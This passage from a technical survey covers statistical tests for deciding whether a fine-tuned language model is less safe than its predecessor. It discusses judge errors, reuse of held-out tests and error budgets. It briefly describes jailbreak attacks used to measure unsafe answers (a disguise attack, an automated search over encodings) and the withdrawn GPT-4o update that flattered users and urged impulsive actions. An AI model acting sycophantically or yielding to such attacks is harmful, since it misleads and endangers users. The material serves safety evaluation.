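CPO's theorem applies separately to each update with the same limit $h$, so the permitted excess doesn't accumulate. With a limit on KL divergence per update, the permitted change does accumulate. At 0.01 nats per update, Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of any outcome to change by up to about 7 percentage points each time, so after 15 updates the total passes 100 points and the bound no longer limits the change.

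Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning run on code had about 4,800 to 6,100 updates, depending on which of the paper's two figures for dataset size is right. Guaranteeing a total rise of at most one percentage point over 6,000 equal steps would require limiting each step to about $6\times10^{-12}$ nats. That limit is far too pessimistic because real steps partly cancel, but ordinary fine-tuning did become less safe with longer training. After training on code, Llama's rate of unsafe answers was 28.5% at five epochs, 36.4% at ten and 45.0% at twenty.

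A bound on a stored refusal, however precise, does not guarantee that the model will behave safely. When Zhang and colleagues built SPF's safety gradient from an example in one harm category, the protection did not always extend to other categories. Even with their general example, after training on code Llama still answered 17.6% of harmful requests disguised by an attack called DRA, down from 73.5% before training.

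The same gap appears in the tail of the results for Entesari and Fazlyab's chance-constrained method. The average harm rate of Qwen-3.5-9B stayed close to the reference on all three tasks, but the harm probability at the 90th percentile of prompts rose from 0.781 to between 0.822 and 0.857. Each rise was only slightly more than one standard deviation across the three seeds, so none is conclusive alone, but all three were in the same direction. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest using a reward model to score the model's own responses instead of relying on stored answers. That would track behaviour more closely, although errors in the reward model would then matter.

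### Which bounds a developer can use

The CPO and SPF theorems are useful for comparing step sizes, but choosing the actual step size still takes trial runs. Dividing $\delta$ by four halves CPO's worst-case excess if $\epsilon_C$ doesn't change. For the same fall in task loss, halving the learning rate halves the main term of SPF's drift bound, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that careful tuning of ordinary settings prevented much of the damage. Chen and colleagues' theorems are more useful for choosing data. They support using original safety examples rather than substitutes, and task data that don't overlap with the safety examples.

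Of these bounds, only the sharper KL inequality could support a claim about a released model, because it doesn't depend on the optimiser, the number of updates or how well a constraint held during training. If the reference release fails 1% of the time and the measured divergence on the same prompts is 0.0039 nats, the candidate's failure rate is at most 2%. The same limit applies to any other kind of response that the reference gives 1% of the time on those prompts, whether or not it is harmful or anyone thought to test for it.

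Few useful updates are likely to meet such a strict condition. The divergence must also be estimated, and with 10,000 sampled responses its standard error would be about 0.0009 nats. A judge could label those same responses to estimate the failure rate directly, to within about 0.3 percentage points, without a worst-case conversion from divergence. Testing the candidate directly therefore gives stronger evidence about failures that the developer knows how to recognise.

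## Testing a candidate before release

A test on new prompts can bound a candidate's safety regression without relying on a theorem about training. Once training ends, the candidate is a fixed policy with some failure rate on the kind of prompt the test samples. The probability of seeing a given number of failures in a random sample depends only on that rate and the sample size, so the same confidence limit applies whether the developer used CPO, Safe RLHF or ordinary fine-tuning.

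The limit holds only if the test prompts did not influence which model is tested. Training on them breaks this condition, and so does choosing among finished candidates by their test scores. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated 100 candidates that had all worsened by slightly more than the tolerance. When they tested each one at a 5% error rate and released any that passed, they released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the error rate by the number of candidates, to 0.05% per test, reduced this to 3.0%. A developer can also compare candidates freely on separate development data and then test only the best one, at the full 5%.

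The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Before training, fix the safety battery, the scoring rule, the judge, the tolerance and the error rate. Keep the test prompts out of training and model selection.
2. Run the reference release and the candidate on the same prompts, with the settings that users will get.
3. Count the four combinations of pass and fail.
4. Compute an upper confidence limit on the worsening.
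5. Release the candidate only if that limit is within the tolerance. Otherwise, keep the reference release in service.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) recommends writing the first step as code that returns pass or fail, and rerunning every earlier test after each change.

The second step matters because software around the model can change its behaviour. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues moved part of Llama-3.1-8B's attention calculation to 8-bit numbers, as operators do to save memory, and its accuracy fell by 0.79 points. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examined public documentation from 13 model developers and hosting companies. None published enough for an outsider to connect a safety test to the system that users reach.

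### A paired comparison on 1,000 items

Suppose both models answer 1,000 prompts once each, with these results:

| | Reference passes | Reference fails |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate passes | 971 | 4 |
| Candidate fails | 9 | 16 |

The reference release fails 20 prompts and the candidate fails 25, so the candidate's measured failure rate is 0.5 percentage points higher. Their results differ on only 13 prompts, including nine that only the candidate fails, which are called negative flips.

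If the models were equally safe, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other. The probability that at least nine of 13 would count against the candidate is then

$$p=\sum_{k=9}^{13}\binom{13}{k}\,2^{-13}=\frac{1093}{8192}\approx 0.13.$$

This is a one-sided version of McNemar's 1947 test, which Kübler and colleagues adapted to detect whether a language model has become worse. At the usual threshold of $p<0.05$, the result does not show a regression.

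To find how large the regression might still be, let $b=9$ be the number of prompts that only the candidate fails, $c=4$ the number that only the reference fails, and $n=1{,}000$. The approximate 95% upper limit on the worsening is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}+1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}=0.005+0.0059=0.0109.$$

The multiplier 1.645 leaves 5% of a normal distribution in one tail. Since the true worsening could be as high as 1.09 points, the test has not shown that it is within the one-point tolerance.

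Using the same prompts for both models makes the test more precise. With two separate sets of 1,000 prompts and the same failure rates, the upper limit would be 1.59 points.

The approximation is poor when disagreements are rare. With no disagreements, it would put the upper limit at zero, which no finite test can justify. Newcombe's interval, which *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) uses for paired comparisons, works better when counts are small. In this example, it gives an upper limit of about 1.2 points.

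### No regression found, or regression ruled out

The $p$-value starts from the assumption that the models are equally safe and asks for evidence of harm. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the candidate has worsened by at least the tolerance and asks for evidence that it hasn't. The developer can run this test by checking whether the upper confidence limit is below the tolerance. Any combination of the two results can occur:

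| Prompts | Only candidate fails | Only reference fails | Measured worsening | Regression detected | Upper limit | One-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 4 | 0.5 points | No ($p=0.13$) | 1.09 points | Not shown to hold |
| 10,000 | 60 | 30 | 0.3 points | Yes ($p=0.001$) | 0.46 points | Holds |
| 1,000 | 25 | 5 | 2.0 points | Yes ($p=0.0002$) | 2.9 points | Exceeded |

The candidate in the second row is almost certainly less safe than its predecessor, but by less than the tolerance the developer chose. The first row is the dangerous case, because a developer who reports "no significant regression" may release a model whose regression exceeds that tolerance.

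If a rule releases every model without a detected regression, a smaller or noisier test makes release more likely. Zhang, Wu and Qian give an example in which a score has fallen by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. The detection rule releases this model 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority rule releases it 0.08% of the time.

The two rules differ more when many categories are tested. In one of their simulations, a candidate had worsened by 0.022 in one of 32 categories, against a tolerance of 0.02, and had improved in all the others. With 512 examples per category, the rule based on detecting harm released the candidate in 99.7% of trials, while the non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%. With only one category, the harm-detection rule's release rate was 92.7%. The rate was higher with 32 categories because the rule divided its 5% error rate among them to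 avoid false alarms, and so required much stronger evidence before calling any of them worse.

A non-inferiority rule doesn't need this division. If a candidate has to pass in every category, a harmful one can be released only if it falsely passes in the category where it exceeds the tolerance, and the probability of that is at most 5%. But a safe candidate with a 90% chance of passing each of eleven independent categories would pass them all only 31% of the time.

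A gate that reports probabilities can have the same weakness as one that blocks release only when it detects harm. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. By default, it allows release if the probability of a regression of more than three points is below 50%, whereas a non-inferiority rule would require about 5% or less. In simulated regressions, the gate's stricter configuration still released 22.2% to 35.1% of the worse systems, compared with 29.3% to 41.8% for a naive gate.

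They treat the two versions' results as independent, which overstates the uncertainty. This is not cautious with a 50% threshold, although they argue that it is. A measured worsening below three points usually passes however uncertain it is, and the extra uncertainty makes it harder to reach the 80% probability at which the gate blocks a release.

### How many items a test needs

The number of prompts depends on the tolerance, on how often the models disagree, and on how much worse the candidate really is. This table gives the approximate number needed for an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence, if the models disagree on 1.3% of prompts as in the example:

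| Tolerance | Candidate equally safe | Candidate worse by half the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 800 | 3,200 |
| 0.5 points | 3,200 | 12,900 |
| 0.1 points | 80,000 | 321,000 |

If the models disagree on 10% of prompts, the 800 becomes about 6,200. Some disagreement comes from the software alone. Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice on 25,282 benchmark questions, and 1.3% of the scores changed. Using different hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%, though in theory none of these changes should affect the answers.

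For very rare failures, the developer can put an upper bound on the candidate's failure rate instead of comparing it with another model's. If the true rate is $r$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-r)^n$. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% requires this probability to be at most 0.05 when $r=0.1\%$, which takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure. If there is one failure, the test needs about 4,700 prompts, and if there are two, it needs about 6,300. The bound also limits the regression, because the failure rate can't have risen by more than its current value.

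Passing every prompt in a small test set rules out much less. With no failures on 330 prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.9%. With no failures in a single category of 30 prompts, it is 9.5%.

These calculations rely on either a normal approximation or pass/fail counts. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit for any bounded score, whatever the shape of its distribution, but it requires far more data. In the earlier example, if the measured worsening stayed at 0.5 points, it would take about 240,000 prompts to bring the upper limit down to one point.

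Zhang, Wu and Qian ran into this problem when they tested small networks that read handwritten digits. They had 35 to 37 test images per digit and a tolerance of three points. Hoeffding's margin with that few images is about 41 points, so a new network would have had to beat the old one by about 38 points on every digit. The old network was already 94.8% accurate, so the gate rejected every candidate, including those from a run in which further training had improved average accuracy. The experiment confirms that the fallback to the old model works, but it includes no successful release.

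Kübler and colleagues suggest saving time by dropping items that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original Llama ten times on 12,032 exam questions and found 5,604 whose score never changed. Dropping such items is reasonable for an exam but not for a safety battery. The reference release should pass most safety prompts every time, so the rule would delete most of the battery, including the malware prompts in the earlier example, which the reference release never failed. Even on the exam, 14% of the flips caused by 4-bit compression were on questions the method would have removed.

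### Repeated responses and related prompts

Cacioli's finding that single runs can mislead also holds for a much newer model. In *Calculation and rejection diverge*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejected nine of 18 flawed items in one run and eight in the next, but its verdict changed on seven of the 18 even though the model was the same.

Generating ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts reduces this noise but does not provide 10,000 independent results. For $n$ prompts with $m$ responses each, the equivalent number of independent results is about

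$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same prompt. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 10,000 responses are worth about 1,800 independent ones. If each prompt always gets the same verdict, $\rho$ is 1 and they are worth 1,000.

This formula applies when the developer wants to know about prompts beyond those in the battery. If the limit covers only the listed prompts, the uncertainty comes entirely from sampling the responses, and the developer can make it as small as needed by collecting more of them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompts each draw an unsafe answer half the time and the rest never do. The standard error of the battery's failure rate is 0.22 percentage points with one response per prompt and 0.07 with ten. But a precise result for those 1,000 prompts is weak evidence about other prompts unless the battery is a fair sample of them, which a hand-picked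 list of attacks usually isn't.

Related prompts cause the same problem as repeated responses. A battery of 3,000 items might consist of 300 attacks, each worded ten ways. If the correlation between wordings is 0.5, the battery is equivalent to about 545 independent items. Seeing no failures then puts an upper limit of 0.55% on the failure rate, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent items would give. A developer who sees no failures can't estimate the correlation, so the cautious choice is to count only the 300 attacks, which gives a limit of 1%.

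To compare models, the developer can resample whole groups of related prompts, much as Li and colleagues resampled whole scenarios in their study of commercial releases. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), which measures how the language of a request affects harm, also groups its main results by the behaviour being tested. It uses McNemar's test only as a check.

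### When the judge is wrong

More prompts reduce sampling error, but they don't correct for a judge that mislabels responses. Han, Jung and Lee (2026) studied this problem in *SURE*, a procedure for reviewing safety updates. SURE uses a fixed test battery, a judge chosen in advance and an exact paired test, and leads to a decision to release, block or escalate. It also produces a short record of the paired counts, the assumptions about the judge, how much the result depends on the choice of test, and a comparison with human labels.

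Han and colleagues applied the paired test to ten pairs of models, each with 12 judge set-ups, and it blocked the update in 56 of the 120 combinations. Replacing it with another paired test changed the decision in only one of 96 comparisons. The choice of judge mattered more. The number of set-ups that led to a block ranged from 0 to 11 across the pairs, so every update blocked under one set-up would have passed under at least one other.

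The judges agreed most on the pairs at those two extremes. The range from 0 to 11 shows that the updates differed, but it doesn't measure how often judges disagree about a typical update.

Five people then labelled 300 cases without knowing how the judges had labelled them. They agreed closely with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Comparing the judges' labels with theirs revealed judges that were stable but uninformative. In an extreme case, a judge that labels every response safe would never record a flip, so every candidate would pass.

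The effect of judge errors depends on whether the error rates are the same for both models. Suppose a judge catches 70% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, whichever model wrote them. If the true rate of unsafe answers rises by one percentage point, the measured rate rises by only 0.68 points, so the developer could correct for this by using a stricter tolerance.

Fine-tuning often changes a model's style, though, and style affects judges' verdicts. *Reliable to Expressive* cites earlier work in which changes of style alone shifted judges' false negative rate, the share of unsafe answers they miss, by up to 24 percentage points. If a judge catches 90% of the reference release's unsafe answers but only 66% of the candidate's, a true rise in unsafe answers from 5% to 6% appears as a fall from 4.5% to 4.0%. With enough prompts, the developer would be very confident that a worse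 model had improved.

Judges can also be unreliable on the attacks that matter most. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with 6,642 human-verified labels and found that the judges' accuracy often fell close to chance when the attacked model, the attack or the type of harm changed.

A judge model can format its verdicts perfectly and still judge poorly. Zeloni and colleagues asked two OpenAI models to identify answers that the supplied documents did not support. The cheaper one, GPT-4.1 nano, made no formatting errors but scored only 0.603 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.783 overall, ranging from 0.62 to 0.88 by subject. The researchers recommend testing a judge on at least 100 cases labelled by two people before it may block a release, and rechecking it whenever the judge model changes. If the evidence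 is missing, their gate returns "not evaluable" instead of a pass.

The example has only 13 disagreements, so people can check them all with little effort. But this check won't find unsafe answers from the candidate among the 971 prompts where the judge passed both models. If people check 300 of those prompts at random and find no unsafe answers, missed failures could still make up about 1% of the battery, which is the entire tolerance.

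### Building the test into training

HC-RLHF adds a held-out test to Safe RLHF. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, first split the available prompts into a training set and a test set. During training, they maximise the reward under a deliberately pessimistic limit on the cost:

$$\bar{C}+K\,s_C\le\tau.$$

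Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of the model's responses, $s_C$ their standard deviation, $\tau$ the limit on expected cost, and $K$ a safety margin. As in Safe RLHF, a changing multiplier enforces the limit. The finished model then answers the $m$ test prompts, and the algorithm returns it only if

$$\bar{C}_{test}+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s_{test}}{\sqrt{m}}\le\tau,$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and $\delta$ is the permitted error rate. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can keep the earlier model.

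The theorem states that the algorithm has at most a $\delta$ probability of returning a model whose expected cost exceeds $\tau$. It can return such a model only if the upper limit falls below the true cost, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ when the limit is valid. The proof does not depend on the pessimistic training, which is meant to make the candidate more likely to pass.

Suppose the costs have a standard deviation of 5, there are 4,000 test prompts, and $\delta=0.1$. The test then requires an average cost only 0.10 below the limit. With the recommended settings for $K$ and training batches of 64 responses, the training target is about 3.4 below the limit. Nearly all of that margin allows for the noise in small batches.

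A $\delta$ of 10% means that an unsafe candidate has at most a 10% chance of passing the test, but the chance that a released model is unsafe can be higher. If training produced only unsafe candidates, up to 10% of them could pass, and every released model would be unsafe.

The t-test's limit is exact only if the average cost is normally distributed. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls a method "semi-safe" when its guarantee needs a false but reasonable assumption like this one. With thousands of test prompts the assumption is usually harmless, although rare, very high costs can still make it inaccurate. The theorem also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, but attackers have good reason to change that mix.

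A more serious weakness is that Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on harm rankings, an approach that had left Dai and colleagues without a usable threshold. Adding 5 to every cost would not change the rankings, so a cost limit of zero has no fixed meaning.

A limit on regression would avoid part of this problem. If the developer subtracts the reference release's cost from the candidate's on each prompt, any constant added to both costs cancels, and $\tau$ becomes the tolerated increase in cost. Chittepu and colleagues did not test this version. The published algorithm also needs to be corrected before use, because it compares the test costs with zero instead of $\tau$. For a limit of −4, the test as written would pass a model with an average cost of −1.

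The experiments used three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with the smallest, at $\tau=0$ and $\delta=0.1$, every candidate passed the test and none was unsafe on a large separate dataset. These results only just support the claim that the failure rate is at most $\delta$, since its 95% upper limit is 9.5%. Because no candidate was unsafe, the trials also don't show whether the test would stop an unsafe model.

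HC-RLHF met all five cost limits tested, from 0 to −12, in single runs with Llama-3.2-3B, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF model's answers less harmful 46 times and more harmful 29 times. HC-RLHF's tighter training limit may explain both results.

POSTPI, introduced in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025), compares a candidate directly with an earlier model. The user chooses any initial policy and an error rate $\delta$, and POSTPI trains and tests a new policy using only a set of human preferences. The probability that it returns a policy worse than the initial one is at most $\delta$, as measured by the true reward behind people's preferences, not a learned estimate of it.

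This guarantee is close to what a developer wants from a release gate, with the reference release as the initial policy. However, it allows no tolerance, so a candidate that is only as good as its predecessor would rarely pass. It also covers only one overall measure of performance, so a gain in usefulness could hide a loss of safety unless the preferences concern safety alone. Tse and colleagues report that the guarantee held in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, so its value for language models is untested.

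Experiments in other fields give better evidence that splitting the data works. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) chooses a policy on one part of the data and compares it with a baseline on the rest. In more than 2,000 repetitions, its error rate stayed at or below 5%.

### After a failed test

A developer whose candidate fails should first check whether the test showed a regression or was merely inconclusive. The result of nine failures against four was inconclusive, and testing more prompts might resolve it. But adding prompts until the result is favourable raises the chance of a false pass, so the developer has to plan any second look in advance. One simple plan allows two looks, each with an error rate of 2.5%, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.96. The candidate would fail the first look, with an upper limit of 1.21 points. If the failure rates stayed the same over 3,000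 prompts, with 27 failures against 12, the limit would be 0.91 points and the candidate would pass.

If the regression is real, the developer can read the failed responses, repair the model and try again. The repaired model is a new candidate influenced by the old test results, so Zhang, Wu and Qian require new test data for each repair, unless the developer planned a valid series of tests from the start. The developer can still use the failed prompts to check that the repair worked, but not to calculate the confidence limit.

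Repeated attempts can raise the risk of a false pass even when each is tested on new data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), a forerunner of HC-RLHF and POSTPI, proposed repeating a tested improvement step. It originally put the chance of ever accepting a bad policy at no more than $2\delta$, but Thomas corrected this two years later to $k\delta$ for $k$ attempts. At a 5% error rate ($\delta = 0.05$), testing ten repaired candidates could therefore carry up to a 50% chance of a false pass. A developer who expects several attempts can divide the 5% among them in advance. The risk also accumulates when a test battery stays in use for many releases.

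*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, sets out six stages after a failure: discover, reproduce, contain, fix, verify and learn. When the consequences could be severe, a different team must verify the fix from the one that made it. The learn stage requires at least one change to the evaluation, which may mean withdrawing evidence that the failure has discredited.

To reproduce a failure, the developer runs the failed prompts several more times on both models and asks people to label the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the regression disappears, the judge may have scored the answers wrongly, and the developer should correct the judge and rescore every response from both models. Correcting only the labels that counted against the candidate would bias the comparison in its favour.

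## Using the same tests release after release

A confidence limit is valid only if the test prompts did not influence the choice of candidate. A developer can easily ensure this for a single release. By the fifth release, however, the developer has read the failures of four earlier models, added training data to fix them and dropped the settings that scored badly. The candidate will therefore tend to do better on the test prompts than on new ones of the same kind, even if no test prompt ever enters the training data.

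Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the effect with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 variables and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. They used half the examples for training and kept the other half as a holdout set for testing. They then selected 500 variables that correlated with the labels in both halves and combined them in a simple classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, even though they had used that set only to choose the variables.

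Developers can overfit to a test even if they learn only whether each model passed. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who starts with the best possible model and tests 50 changes to it on the same 100 cases, at a 10% error rate per test. In 75% of the simulations, at least one inferior model passed. The model's ranking accuracy appeared to rise by at least 0.02 in the tests, but it actually fell by 0.025 on average.

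Ordinary reuse seems to do less harm than that developer's attempt to exploit the test. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis that found little severe overfitting across more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine learning contests.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the developer and the holdout set. The developer can study a separate development set freely. For each question, such as a candidate's failure rate, the algorithm compares the answers from the two sets:

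1. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the development answer.
2. Otherwise, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget $B$.
3. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The developer therefore learns very little about the holdout set unless the development set is misleading. With probability at least $1-\beta$, all $m$ answers are within $\tau$ of the truth, provided the development set misleads fewer than $B$ times. By the constants in the proof, a sufficient holdout size is

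$$n \ge \frac{1536\,B\,\ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}.$$

The number of questions has little effect on how many prompts the formula requires, but its constant is huge. For 12 questions, a budget of one, 95% confidence and an accuracy of one percentage point, the formula gives about 105 million prompts. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the proof's settings for direct use. With looser settings and 10,000 holdout examples, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in their random-label experiment, but its answers could be off by up to four percentage points, too imprecise for a one-point tolerance.

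Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for contests in which people submit many models. It publishes a new score only after a clear improvement. If $\hat r_t$ is the failure rate of submission $t$ on the hidden test and $\eta$ is a fixed step, the published score is

$$R_t = \begin{cases} \hat r_t \text{, rounded to a multiple of } \eta, & \text{if } \hat r_t < R_{t-1}-\eta,\\ R_{t-1}, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

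The published score stays close to the true failure rate of the best submission so far, even if the developer designs every submission in response to earlier scores. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the error is at most of the order of $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. This guarantee also requires a large test set, with about 4.3 million items needed to keep the error within two points with 95% confidence for 12 submissions and a step of one point.

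The Ladder did much better in practice than its theorem guarantees. Blum and Hardt attacked it by submitting random answers, keeping the ones that scored well and taking a majority vote among them. On a test with 4,000 yes/no items and ordinary scoring, with 1,000 random submissions, the vote would score about 61% without any knowledge of the subject. A version of the Ladder that requires an improvement of more than one standard error showed only a small bias under this attack. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, the rankings hardly changed.

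The Ladder is inadequate as a release gate, though, because it doesn't show how much worse a candidate is than the best model so far. If the best model fails 2% of the battery, the Ladder outputs "2%" both for a candidate that fails 2.3% and for one that fails 40%. A developer could use it to track progress, but would still need a non-inferiority test to limit regression.

More teams or more harm categories can weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the Ladder needs data in proportion to the number of separate accounts, so ten teams with separate accounts would need about ten times as much. Allouah and Duchi prove that, in the worst case, the required test set grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a ceiling proportional to $\sqrt{k}$.

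Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. When the feedback gave results by criterion, the attacker's model ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the feedback was a single score. These attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than a release process would, and they leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development. A simple precaution is to test every harm category but tell the developers only whether the candidate passed overall.

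### Dividing the error allowance over a series

A test that wrongly passes 5% of bad candidates will eventually pass one. The chance of at least one wrong pass in twelve independent bad releases is

$$1-0.95^{12}\approx 0.46.$$

This risk comes on top of the worsening that the tolerance permits at each release. To keep the total risk at 5%, developers can divide the 5% among the tests. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) shows that the right divisor depends on what developers learn between tests. If they learn nothing until all $H$ tests are over, the divisor is $H$. If they are told "pass" or "fail" after each test, the next model can depend on the whole sequence of answers. There are $2^H$ possible sequences, so the divisor is $2^H$.

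The table applies both rules to the earlier example, in which the tolerance is one point, the models disagree on 1.3% of prompts, and an equally safe candidate should have an 80% chance of passing. The figures are rough, especially for the smallest error rate.

| Use of the battery | Error rate per test | Multiplier | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release | 5% | 1.64 | 800 |
| Twelve releases, results withheld | 0.42% | 2.64 | 1,600 |
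| Twelve releases, each result known | 0.0012% | 4.22 | 3,300 |
| Twelve releases, new battery each time | 0.42% | 2.64 | 1,600 each, 19,000 in total |

A company can't hide a release gate's results from its developers, because they can see whether it releases the model. Reusing one larger battery still seems to take much less work than writing twelve. But that calculation applies only if developers learn just one word per test, not if they read the failed responses to repair the model.

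Dividing the allowance equally is also wasteful when most candidates are good. Feng, Pennello and colleagues recycle the allowance from each successful test by adding it to later tests. This is legitimate because a correct pass uses up none of the allowance, and the procedure already limits the probability of a wrong pass. In a simulation of 15 mostly beneficial updates, equal division approved two on average and simple recycling approved 4.5. A version that also used the similarity between successive models approved 5, and one that used the models' similarity to updates planned in advance approved 5.5.

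In the extreme case, a developer who expects every candidate to pass can give the first test the full 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad candidate, and carry that 5% over to the next test after each pass. If all twelve candidates are bad, the second is tested only if the first wrongly passes, so the chance that any bad candidate passes is 5%, compared with 46% if all twelve were tested at 5% each. But the developer has to retire the battery at the first failure. If each candidate is good and has an 80% chance of passing, a battery lasts for four passes on average.

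### Three separate sets of prompts

Safety examples used to limit training can't also be used to test the resulting model. Constrained training changes the model until it meets the limit on those examples, so a pass on them shows only that the training software worked. The model could have memorised safe answers to a few hundred prompts and become less safe on all others. For example, Entesari and Fazlyab's limit on stored safe answers did not always prevent an increase in harmful answers to new prompts.

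A developer therefore needs three sets:

| Set | Who sees it | Purpose | When to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training constraint | Training software and developers | Compute the safety gradient, cost or constraint | Whenever training requires it |
| Development test | Developers, including all responses | Compare candidates, choose settings, check repairs | Add retired release tests to it |
| Sealed release test | A separate team; developers learn only pass or fail | Decide on each release | When developers see its items or the error allowance runs out |

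Renggli and colleagues' system divides the work in the same way, with one team supplying the test data and another submitting models. The system counts how often the test has run and raises an alarm when it reaches the limit. The developers can then have the old test for their own use.

The developer should keep each attack, with all its variants, in one set, because a random split could put two wordings of the same attack in different sets. Public sources also cause accidental overlap. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which presents a dataset for training models to refuse in a psychologically informed way, found that 37 of the 440 basic prompts in the SORRY-Bench safety test were also in its training data, since both collections drew on public safety datasets. It removed the duplicates before reporting results.

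A public test may already be in the starting model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across 20 benchmarks, some base models could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's base model can't rule out such a leak by checking only their own training data.

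### Behaviour that no item measures

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, passed its tests but had to be withdrawn within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

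The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the launch, the model had generally done well on OpenAI's automated evaluations. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Researchers there were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

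OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes that had looked beneficial individually had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so some of the sycophancy may have shown up as an improvement in the A/B test.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination could now block a launch, even on expert judgment alone. It also planned trial releases to volunteers in some cases. These promises come from the company's own account, which includes no figures for how much the model's behaviour had changed.

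A larger battery or a stricter error rate would not have caught this regression, because both make a test more precise only about what it already measures. Developers also cannot assume that one safety score will reflect another. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. With so few models, the true correlation could be as strong as about 0.4 in either direction. In OpenAI's case, monitoring after launch and having an earlier version ready to restore limited the damage.

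### Old attacks on new models

A fixed set of tests can also miss weaknesses in behaviour that it does measure. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models with an automated search for attacks. The search started from 400 public harmful requests, varied the disguise and encoding, and kept the most successful attack for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. A small Llama model judged the responses. Mitra ran the search three times per model with different random seeds.

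| Model | Harmful answers after search (± standard deviation) | Harmful answers to starting requests | Non-refusals after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, 7B | 21.3% ± 3.7 | 5.2% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 19.0% ± 10.6 | 5.2% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 33.7% ± 1.3 | 11.3% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 12.3% ± 4.2 | 4.6% | 33.9% |

Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run. With three runs per model, even complete separation gives a $p$-value of 0.10, so Mitra doesn't claim statistical significance. The generations also differ in size and architecture, and Gemma 3 was the first to accept images, so the rise can't be attributed to fine-tuning.

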